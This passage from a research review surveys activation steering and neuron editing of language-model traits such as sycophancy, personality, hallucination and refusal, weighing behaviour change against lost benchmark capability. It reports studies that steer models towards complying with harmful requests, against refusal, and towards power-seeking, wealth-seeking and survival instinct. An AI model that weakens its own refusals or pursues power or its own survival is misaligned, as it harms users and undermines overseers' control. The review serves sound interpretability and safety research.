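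Steering these heads also did less harm than steering the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues had a language model rate each response for trait and coherence from 0 to 100, then compared the trait scores that each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, the average trait score was 60.7 when steering the three heads and 17.8 when steering the residual stream after the feed-forward block. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 combinations of model, persona and direction.

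These results seem to conflict with the twelve-unit experiment, which found the most useful heads in layers 10 to 16 of the same model but removed only part of its sycophancy. The two experiments may have measured different things. Izawa and colleagues used a system prompt to make the model sycophantic, so the heads they switched off could be the ones that carry a requested style into the response. The model's sycophancy on two-choice items could depend on other parts. Switching off the heads that carry style might then also reduce the model's ability to play a role on request, a useful capability that MMLU doesn't test.

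The separation was weaker for harmful traits. When Izawa and colleagues amplified the evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona, steering the three heads sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores more than steering the residual stream did. They conclude that harmful responses come from circuits that partly overlap with those for factual reasoning and instruction following. In two larger models, of 12 and 30 billion parameters, they found style heads in several layers instead of one, so these heads may be confined to a single layer only in small models.

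### Damage that benchmarks miss

Izawa and colleagues also tested whether standard benchmarks reveal the damage from steering the residual stream. MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, didn't reliably track coherence either. Scores for following instructions did fall, but only at strengths where the text was already incoherent.

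This weakens the evidence from Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, who used MMLU as their only test of capability. They trained a linear classifier at every layer to recognise whether a response was neurotic, extraverted or agreeable. For each new token, their method checks the activation h at each layer. If the classifier doesn't already recognise the target personality, the method adds

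Δ = (log(p / (1 − p)) − b − w·h) · w / |w|²

where w and b are the classifier's weights and bias for the target, and p is the probability that the edit should reach. This is the smallest shift that brings the classifier's score to the required level.

The edits lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's MMLU accuracy from 64.8% to 63.2–63.5%, depending on the target personality. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point for Llama 2 7B Chat and for Llama 3.1 8B before chat training. These losses are small for a method that may alter every layer at every token. But some of the edits hardly worked. For example, edits towards agreeableness succeeded in only 2–3% of cases in all three models when the prompt asked for a neurotic answer.

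Even a successful edit can produce text whose quality is hard to judge. In an example from Ju and colleagues, the model describes the Venetian island of Murano as "gaudy, gaudy, gaudy" and interrupts itself with shudders. The passage could be a good imitation of anxiety or the start of a breakdown in the model's language, and a multiple-choice benchmark wouldn't distinguish the two.

### The claim of separate subspaces

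*The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim for separation. It holds that personality and reasoning occupy largely perpendicular subspaces of a model's activations. If so, the overlap term in the formula for capability loss would be close to zero, and steering personality would have little or no effect on reasoning.

Wang's experiments don't test this claim directly. They use a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters and train an encoder to predict characters' Big Five scores from text. A penalty in the training objective pushes the directions for different traits to be perpendicular:

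penalty = |WᵀW − I|²

The columns of W are the trait directions, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the training itself encourages the separation between traits. The penalty does not depend on the angle between a trait and reasoning.

Wang's claim remains a hypothesis. The other evidence for it is a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 characters, in which those with similar levels of openness tend to lie close together. Such plots distort distances and angles, and this one contains no reasoning tasks. Wang also reports that the text stays coherent over a range of steering strengths, and calls the loss on intelligence benchmarks negligible, but gives no scores.

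### Neurons that predict hallucination

A small group of neurons can also predict a trait well without being specific to it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity predicts when a model is inventing an answer. They asked each model the same TriviaQA questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured the size of each neuron's contribution relative to the total output of its feed-forward block, concentrating on the tokens that state the answer. They then trained a classifier with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

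The classifiers kept fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they kept roughly ten out of nearly 460,000. Using only those neurons, the classifier identified invented answers on TriviaQA with 70% accuracy, compared with 56% using the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on the models before chat training, which fits the idea that chat models reuse mechanisms that formed earlier.

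Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, give in to a user's doubts and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination and sycophancy are two examples. Editing a tiny set of neurons could therefore change several traits together.

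The experiment provides little evidence about general capability. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty partly based on how well the model answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed, so a good TriviaQA score wouldn't be independent evidence that the edit was harmless. They also say that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

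In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on two Gemma models with 4 billion parameters. They also found small sets of neurons that predicted hallucination, but the sets were partly arbitrary. Of 22 neurons selected from one model on three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside their set. If two neurons rise and fall together, either one is enough for the classifier, and the penalty tends to remove the other. Repeating the selection on resampled data often gave a rather different set.

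Suppressing nine of these neurons lowered the model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the small drop could be general damage. Because the scoring counted a refusal to answer as wrong, the remaining loss could mean that the model knew less or that it admitted ignorance more often, which would be an improvement. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities and call testing them the most important next step.

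### Sycophantic and justified agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from agreement with a user who is right. If c is the user's claim, y* is the correct answer and y is the model's answer, then

sycophantic agreement: y = c, but c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c = y*

If the correct answer is 6 and the user says 5, a model that replies 5 shows sycophantic agreement. If it also calls the user fantastic, it shows sycophantic praise, which the paper counts as a separate behaviour. The paper argues that sycophancy has no single underlying function and that its forms are causally separate. If so, an engineer could change one form without changing the others. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also cites a finding that different mechanisms produce sycophantic agreement and praise.

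Sycophantic and genuine agreement could still share the part that carries the user's claim. Suppose the claim adds 3 to the model's preference for the user's answer, and the model's own knowledge adds 2 if the user is right and subtracts 2 if the user is wrong. The model agrees whenever the total is positive.

| Edit | Preference when the user is wrong | Preference when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
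| None | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Halve the effect of the user's claim | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |
| Subtract 6 whatever the user says | 1 − 6 = −5 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

Sycophantic and genuine agreement use the same part of the model, but weakening that part so that the user's claim has half its usual effect removes the sycophantic agreement and preserves the genuine agreement. Subtracting a constant instead makes the model contradict users even when they are right. Luo and colleagues saw signs of this in three of their four steering tests.

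The more precise edit still reduces accuracy when the model is wrong and the user is right. The model's knowledge then counts against the correct answer, so its preference for that answer falls from 1 to −0.5 and it rejects a valid correction. This loss would not show up in a test limited to questions the model can answer correctly on its own.

Other forms of agreement may need different edits. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) notes that two models can have the same sycophancy score for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict. It adds that politeness and cooperation can be useful but look like sycophancy. An edit that lowers a combined score might do so mainly by making the model less polite.

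### Why the experiments disagree

The choice of benchmark probably accounts for much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | What the edit changes | Test of capability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, NPTI | About 20,000 neurons | GSM8K | −16.0 and −40.8 on average |
| Zheng and colleagues, DPN-LE | About 1,400 neurons | GSM8K | −10.3 and −5.1 on average |
| Twelve-unit removal | Nine heads and three slices | Two-choice science questions | −3 |
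| Ju and colleagues | Activations at every layer | MMLU | −1.6 to +0.1 |

Small errors accumulate over the steps of a GSM8K problem. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 90% of ten-step problems. If an edit lowers its accuracy per step to 97%, it solves only 74% of them, although its accuracy on one-step questions falls by only 2 points. The difference between NPTI's results on GSM8K and on short-answer tests fits this pattern. None of the experiments that found separation used GSM8K, so they could have missed the kind of damage that was most severe under NPTI.

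However, a low GSM8K score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost the ability to calculate. A model playing an incurious or careless character may skip steps or answer flippantly, and the low score would then result from the requested personality. Reading the incorrect solutions would help to distinguish this from impaired arithmetic, as would asking the edited model to continue a calculation that someone else had carefully begun.

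The edits also differ in how much they change a trait. NPTI and DPN-LE are meant to produce extreme personalities, while removing the twelve units lowered sycophancy by 19 points and left most of it in place. A fair comparison would adjust each method to change the same trait by the same amount before measuring capability. Counting the edited neurons is a poor substitute, because a large change to a few important neurons can disturb a model more than a small change to thousands.

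Some traits may share more of the model with general tasks than others do. Raising neuroticism with DPN-LE lowered the GSM8K score by 19 points, while lowering conscientiousness in the same model at the same strength setting lowered it by only 2. The researcher who reduced sycophancy with 12 units had earlier found no single layer in Qwen where compression hurt agreeableness more than science questions. The claim that a trait has no separately editable part may therefore be roughly true of one trait and false of another in the same model.

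## How far can a trait be steered before capability falls?

How much a trait edit harms capability depends on how strongly the engineer steers the model. Wolf and colleagues' bounds suggest that weak steering should do little harm relative to its benefit, because the benefit grows in proportion to the steering strength, while the harm grows with its square. In practice, the important measure is how much the trait has changed by the time capability starts to fall.

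### Steering with features in 2024

Two studies from 2024 made early measurements of how steering affects capability. Both steered along *features*, which are directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoder learns these directions without anyone writing contrasting examples of a trait. Researchers then infer what a direction represents from the texts on which it is active.

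Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers added each feature at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU changed little for any feature. Outside that range it fell sharply, and the model sometimes became unusable. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, an estimate too noisy to reveal small losses.

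At strengths between −5 and 5, the features changed the model's behaviour, but not only in the ways their labels suggested. Raising a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. At a strength of 5, a feature for balancing multiple perspectives lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

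In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) could steer their model much less before its capability fell. To make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests, they held a feature linked to refusal at a fixed high value on every token. The figures are percentages, and the refusal figures come from a test set called Wild Guard.

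| Refusal feature | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark results, so refusals don't explain the model's lower scores. On MMLU, the model chose option (C) far more often than any other letter, which looks like general damage. A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 59.1%.

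Much of this damage probably came from the method, which forces a feature to be strongly active on every token whether or not it is relevant. When the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead of refusal, some benchmark scores fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses from amplifying refusal therefore don't necessarily mean that refusal relies on the same mechanisms as arithmetic and factual recall.

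### Choosing the strength under a capability budget

O'Brien and colleagues picked strengths that balanced more refusals against the losses they could see. Raj instead decided in advance how much loss to allow, and then looked for the largest change in behaviour within that limit. The four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Besides sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, Raj steered four behaviours from tests of advanced-AI risks:

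- corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown
- survival instinct, or preferring to keep running
- myopic reward, or preferring an immediate reward to a better one later
- coordination with other AI systems

With four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less), there were 56 cases for each budget. Raj handled each case in four steps:

1. Build a difference-of-means vector at every layer from one part of the data, which for sycophancy was 900 pairs.
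2. Choose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. Raj added and subtracted the vector at every layer, then tried a range of strengths up to 2 at the nine layers around the best one. The chosen layer was the one where the largest increase and the largest decrease in the behaviour added up to the most.
3. At that layer, measure MMLU, HellaSwag and the harder set of ARC at each strength, and keep the strength that changes the behaviour most without breaking the budget on any of the three.
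4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on new behavioural items and new benchmark questions.

Suppose that steering at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 lowers a sycophancy score by 4, 9, 14 and 17 points, and that the largest loss within the confidence intervals for any benchmark is 0.8, 2.1, 3.4 and 6.0 points, respectively. The strongest steering that keeps this loss within 1 point is 0.5. A 3-point limit allows a strength of 1, and a 5-point limit allows 1.5. If even the weakest steering could lower a benchmark score by 1.2 points, the model would not be steered under the 1-point limit.

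The chosen layers were 35–52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral, and 63–70% of the way through Qwen. The best layer for sycophancy in Qwen was 18, where compressing the feed-forward block had also hurt that trait most. Raj ignored capability when choosing layers, so another layer might have had nearly the same effect with less damage to capability. The results therefore apply to this procedure and don't show the best that steering could do.

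### How many settings survived

A setting passed if the behaviour change was still clear on the new items and scores on all three benchmarks stayed within the budget on the new questions.

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Survived on new data | Survivors as a share of steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

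When capability was allowed to fall by at most 1 point, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable steering strength. The other 24 were tested, and 23 passed the behavioural part but only 9 passed the capability part. Even a harmless edit often fails such a strict test, so these results don't show that useful steering usually lowers capability by more than a point.

Sampling error matters less with a budget of 3 points, where 11 settings failed on capability and 7 on behaviour, including 3 that failed on both. Some failures are to be expected because Raj chose the strongest setting that stayed within the budget. This favours strengths that did well on the selection questions by luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. Only three more settings survived when the budget rose from 3 points to 5.

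No model was consistently the most tolerant of steering. Under the 1-point budget, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 steered cases surviving, while none of Llama 2's 3 survived. Under the 3-point budget, Qwen had the most survivors, 12 of 14, and Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14.

### What a gain of 0.124 means

Raj's behavioural score is a probability. If z⁺ is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and z⁻ the logit of the other answer, the score for one item is

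p = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

The behaviour score is the average of p over all items. Raj found that the learned vectors raised it by an average of 0.124 (12.4 points), while the control vectors barely changed it. The gain was nearly the same, 0.125, on the data used to choose the settings, so almost none of it came from choosing settings that happened to suit that data.

A gain of 0.124 is an average change in probability, not the share of answers that changed. If the model gives the sycophantic answer a probability of 0.70, steering by that amount lowers the probability to 0.576, and the sycophantic answer is still the more likely one. If the probability starts at 0.55, it falls to 0.426, and the other answer becomes more likely. The same average could also come from a complete reversal on about an eighth of the items and no change on the rest.

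The same drop in p also requires stronger steering when the model is nearly certain. Lowering p from 0.70 to 0.576 requires reducing the gap between the two logits by about 0.54, but lowering it from 0.97 to 0.846 requires reducing the gap by 1.77.

The average covers both directions of steering and all three budgets. Gains varied by model, averaging 0.168 for Llama 2 and 0.163 for Mistral but only 0.088 for Llama 3.1 and 0.081 for Qwen. These changes in tendency are moderate and fall far short of removing a trait.

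### Abilities that the budget did not protect

Raj then evaluated the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 percentage points on average, although the budget had limited the loss on the other three benchmarks to 3 points.

The size of this loss is uncertain because the test had only 64 questions, so a 10-point loss is six or seven questions. If steering changes whether the model is right on a fifth of the questions, the 95% margin is about 11 points, and a real loss of 10 would often go undetected. Only 14 of the 56 cases had a confidence interval that excluded zero loss. The average is more reliable, but the cases aren't independent. Each model's 14 cases share the same questions and the same unsteered run, so if the unsteered model got a few problems right by luck, the loss would look larger in all of them.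 Still, stronger steering tended to go with larger losses (a rank correlation of 0.57), as we would expect if the damage is real.

NPTI's personality edits also lowered scores more on GSM8K than on short-answer tests, probably because errors accumulate over the steps of a worked solution.

Raj measured general language prediction on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rose by 6.63% on average, so the steered models gave the actual next token roughly 6% less probability. This test is much more precise than the GSM8K test because it uses 32,768 predictions per model. Perplexity also rose more consistently with steering strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Strength is the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

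### New subjects and written answers

A trait should show up across unrelated subjects, so a vector that reduces sycophancy on one subject ought to reduce it on others. Raj's sycophancy items cover two areas, opinions about research on language technology and opinions about politics. Raj built a vector from each area and tested it on the other. Sycophancy changed as intended in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, area and direction, but only 9 of those changes were clear enough to rule out chance. In the nine cases where the vector had clearly worked in its own area, it typically had a little under half as much effect in the other.

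In Llama 3.1, a vector built from the research questions lowered sycophancy by 26.4 points on other research questions but by only 7.0 points on political ones. In Mistral, the same kind of vector made political answers slightly more sycophantic. The vector evidently captures something about the subject as well as the trait. Engineers who measure sycophancy only on the kind of question they used to build the vector will overestimate how well the edit works.

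The hallucination vectors worked in a new setting when the answers were still two-choice. On 150 TruthfulQA questions, which test common misconceptions, 7 of 8 combinations moved in the intended direction, by 3.5 to 9.2 points. But in free text, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both worsened the judge's grade by the same amount.

The effect of steering carried over to free text best for sycophancy, whose grade fell with steering against it and rose with steering towards it. The effect was larger on the research prompts than on the political ones. Steering against refusal lowered its grade on the 0–4 scale from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards it did not raise the grade, which was 2.51. Raj did not check the judge's grades against human ratings.

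Some steered models also failed to stop writing. Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens in 7 of 24 replies when steered against refusal and in 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts from the grading in every condition. This kept the comparison fair, but the average grades therefore leave out the clearest cases of damage.

### Which behaviours steer well

Seven behaviours are too few to show which kinds respond best to steering. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, always steering at layer 15, and compared steering with a simple prompt that told the same model who to play. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each response showed the target behaviour, from 0 to 100.

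| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as sycophancy or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering works well for changing a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. To imitate Marie Curie, a model has to retrieve facts about radium and her life, and adding one fixed vector may not make it do so. By this reasoning, sycophancy should be a relatively good target, since it concerns how the model responds rather than its knowledge.

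However, the ranking of behaviours by steerability depends on how the strength is set. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest peak scores, while personality and misalignment peaked lower and declined sooner. Layer 15 may also suit some behaviours better than others, since Raj's best layers for Llama 3.1 ranged from 12 to 16.

In the strength experiment, trait scores rose as steering got stronger, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question declined throughout. Settings past the peak are therefore not useful, because they weaken the trait and make the text worse. Averaged over all trials, steering scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. If those averages include the strongest settings, they exaggerate how much steering harms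 the text at a sensible strength.

The loss of coherence also makes the misalignment results harder to interpret. Steering raised the hallucination score more than 60 points above what prompting achieved, and Bas and Novak take this as a sign that such failures are easy to trigger. But a model that can no longer respond coherently to the question will also produce false statements, so general damage could explain part of the increase.

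Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples predicts its success. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was almost zero (−0.05). The amount of data seemed more useful, since vectors for the vegan persona tolerated stronger steering before quality collapsed when they were built from more examples. All of these experiments add a behaviour, and removing one the model already has may be easier or harder.

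### Steering one trait moves others

Steering can change traits that nobody meant to change, even when it doesn't lower benchmark scores. Raj tested this by steering one of the seven behaviours and measuring the other six. The added vector always had a fifth of the typical length of the residual stream, and Raj repeated the test at seven depths in each model. The other behaviours changed by about 3.6 points on average at 42% of the way through the network, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, Raj had also chosen a layer at 42% depth for most behaviours, so spillover seems to be greatest where steering works best.

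The cosine between two behaviours' vectors predicted this spillover poorly. Its rank correlation with the signed change was 0.29, so similar vectors tended to move behaviours the same way, but its correlation with the size of the change was only 0.04.

A small calculation shows why this can happen. Steering adds αv to the state. For small α, this changes the logit gap for another behaviour by about

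change = α (g · v)

where g is the direction to which later layers are most sensitive when they produce that behaviour. The cosine uses a different vector, the one that a researcher extracted from examples of the behaviour. Suppose the vector for warmth is (1, 0) and the one for sycophancy is (0, 1), so their cosine is zero. If later layers respond to (0.3, 0.9) when they produce sycophancy, steering towards warmth still increases sycophancy by 0.3α.

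Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, found the same problem with the Big Five personality traits. They steered LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct towards and away from each trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to a personality interview from 1 to 5. They then adjusted the five vectors until all of them were at right angles and repeated the test. For the Llama model, the differences between steering up and steering down were:

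| Trait steered | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | Change in that trait, vectors at right angles | Largest change in another trait, vectors at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 | Agreeableness, +2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −2.5 |
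| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, +2.8 | 3.7 | Neuroticism, −3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 | Agreeableness, −3.1 |

Steering openness changed neuroticism more than it changed openness. Setting the vectors at right angles to each other hardly helped, as the average of the largest unintended changes fell only from 3.1 to 2.9. It also seems to have made the text less fluent. When openness was steered up, fluency was about 4.4, compared with 5.0 in the group's earlier work, and when it was steered down, fluency was about 2.8, compared with 3.8. In the Ministral model, steering neuroticism changed neuroticism by only 0.7 points but changed extraversion by 1.2.

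Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis, making it more open, agreeable, conscientious and outgoing together. The judge could have produced some of this pattern, because steering down made the text clumsier and the judge may give clumsy answers low marks for every desirable trait. Bhandari and colleagues did not include a comparison with random vectors that do equal damage, which would help to separate the two explanations. But this possible bias in the judge can't explain everything, because steering towards conscientiousness with the separated vectors lowered extraversion by 1.1 points.

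Edits don't always spill over this much. Switching off 12 units behind Qwen's sycophancy barely changed its agreeableness, although that edit was fairly weak.

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) report more favourable results for controlling single traits in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They steered the Big Five personality traits in 13 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, increasing the strength until the models' written answers to everyday scenarios became less fluent. Up to the best strength, the target trait usually changed almost in proportion to the strength, and a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in 89% of cases. Steering affected the target trait more than the other traits.

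Other traits still moved with the steered one. Blas and colleagues measured this with a leakage score, which was 0.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.7 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They describe the score as the movement of the other traits per unit of steering, but they compute it from correlations, which measure how consistently two traits move together, not how far. If openness rises from 2 to 5 while extraversion rises in step from 3.0 to 3.1, the correlation is perfect even though extraversion barely changes. The leakage scores therefore can't be used to determine whether other traits moved less here than in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment.

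Blas and colleagues report negligible effects on fluency but did not test any unrelated ability. They scored fluency with a classifier trained to recognise grammatically acceptable sentences, which can still make little sense. With a sadism vector active, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote an essay on *Finding Nemo* that they present as fluent. In it, the father becomes a sadist, a "fish who is a diver" then rescues him, and his name changes from Marlin to Martin by the end.

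## Can an intervention be shaped to spare capability?

Most of the steering experiments so far add one fixed vector to the activations at every token, whether or not the trait is present. This crude procedure may cause some of the damage. For example, steering three style heads instead of the whole residual stream usually left the text more coherent. Several methods from 2026 shape the intervention to avoid a suspected cause of damage.

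### A cheaper shift along the same direction

Steering moves an activation along every feature direction that overlaps with the added vector. But an engineer who wants to move it by a fixed amount along a trait direction d can choose among many shifts, because extra movement at right angles to d doesn't affect that amount. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) look for the shift that disturbs other features least. They measure the disturbance as

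damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the activation before steering and x the activation afterwards. The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over general text, so it records which coordinates tend to be large together. A shift costs more if it runs along directions in which activations are often large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions most.

Their method, COAST, also keeps the length of the activation fixed. Without that constraint, the best shift δ is easy to derive. The task is to minimise δᵀΣδ while keeping d·δ = 1. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Σδ, must point along d, because otherwise a small movement at right angles to d would lower the cost. Therefore

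δ ∝ Σ⁻¹d

Suppose d = (1, 0), and Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it, so the two coordinates usually rise and fall together. Plain steering adds (1, 0), which costs 1. The weighted shift is (1, −0.8), which moves the trait by the same amount but costs only

1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36

If a capability again depends on the score along u = (0.6, 0.8), plain steering changes that score by 0.6. The weighted shift changes it by only −0.04, because its movement in the second coordinate almost cancels its movement in the first.

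The weighted shift can harm a capability that depends only on the second coordinate, because it changes that coordinate by −0.8, while plain steering leaves it unchanged. The weighted shift is also longer, and it pushes apart two coordinates that normally move together, which leaves the model in a more unusual state. COAST therefore relies on the model making little use of the directions in which its activations are usually small.

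### How much the weighting helps

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests and measured accuracy on six benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. At the same rate of compliance, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition did.

Most of this advantage probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed. COAST reduces to an older method called Slerp if Σ weights all directions equally. Slerp rotates the activation towards d without changing its length, and the two methods performed almost equally well. The figures are percentages, averaged over a range of steering strengths.

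| Model | Compliance, Slerp | Compliance, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST | GSM8K, Slerp | GSM8K, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 62.0 |

COAST did slightly better on GSM8K in all four models, which is encouraging because steering often harms multi-step arithmetic more than short answers. But the gains are at most 2.3 points, on 100 questions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Slerp sometimes did better because COAST's step-by-step search for a solution can overshoot.

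They also found that their damage measure predicts lost accuracy. In Qwen2.5-14B, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. However, each data point was a steering method at a particular strength. Stronger steering raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so any measure that grows with strength, including the plain distance between x and h, would correlate with accuracy. A better test would compare shifts of equal length in different directions, to see whether those with lower damage scores reduce accuracy less.

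### Keeping attention on the important words

*Don't Lose Focus* traces the damage to a more specific cause. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study a form of steering that adds a vector r to the queries of the attention heads instead of to the residual stream. A head's attention depends on how well its query matches the key of each earlier token. With steering strength λ, the gap between the scores of tokens a and b changes by

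change in gap = λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √m

where k_a and k_b are the tokens' keys and m is their dimension. If steering raises every score equally, the head's attention doesn't change.

Suppose an attention head processing a word problem gives the price of a pizza a score of 4 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. The price then receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + 20), or 73% of the attention. If steering narrows the gap from 4 to 2, the price receives 27%. Something like this seems to happen in practice. When a Llama model was steered towards power-seeking, its output included the false claim that a maths problem didn't give the cost of the pizza.

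On ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250 typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, and stronger steering moved more.

Their first remedy was to remove every major component of r that affects relative attention scores. They adapted this from the earlier method AlphaSteer, whose *null-space constraint* restricts an edit to directions that ordinary activations don't use. This constraint is the limiting case of the weighted cost: if the two coordinates in the COAST example always moved together exactly, the shift (1, −1) would have a weighted cost of zero. But for query steering, the constraint removed most of the effect on behaviour along with the damage, even when the removed directions accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys.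 The steering evidently worked largely through the same directions that the heads use to find information, as expected from the readout argument.

Their second remedy, SKOP, blocks only the movement of attention from focus tokens to the tail:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks and record the differences between the keys of focus tokens and those of tail tokens.
2. For each head, find the few directions U that account for 90% of the size of these differences.
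3. Remove those directions from the steering vector, so that r becomes r − UUᵀr.
4. Use the reduced vector only in the 20% of heads where the original would disturb attention most, and the original vector in the others.

The reduced vector can still move attention from one focus token to another, which may be how it continues to affect behaviour.

### What SKOP preserves

The table compares SKOP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with plain steering and with two methods that adapt to the prompt. CAST steers only when the prompt meets a condition, and SADI scales selected parts of the activation according to the input. The behaviour column averages a judge's ratings, from 1 to 4, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, all of which the researchers were trying to increase. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of answers that are both true and informative, which was another steering target.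 IFBench tests instruction following. All columns except behaviour are percentages.

| Method | Behaviour | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Plain, residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Plain, queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| CAST | 2.08 | 58.2 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
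| SADI | 2.43 | 75.9 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP changed behaviour almost as much as plain query steering did. Averaged over the four capability tests, the model lost 55% of its original score with plain query steering and 7% with SKOP. SKOP's largest drop was on GSM8K, where the score still fell by 8.6 points.

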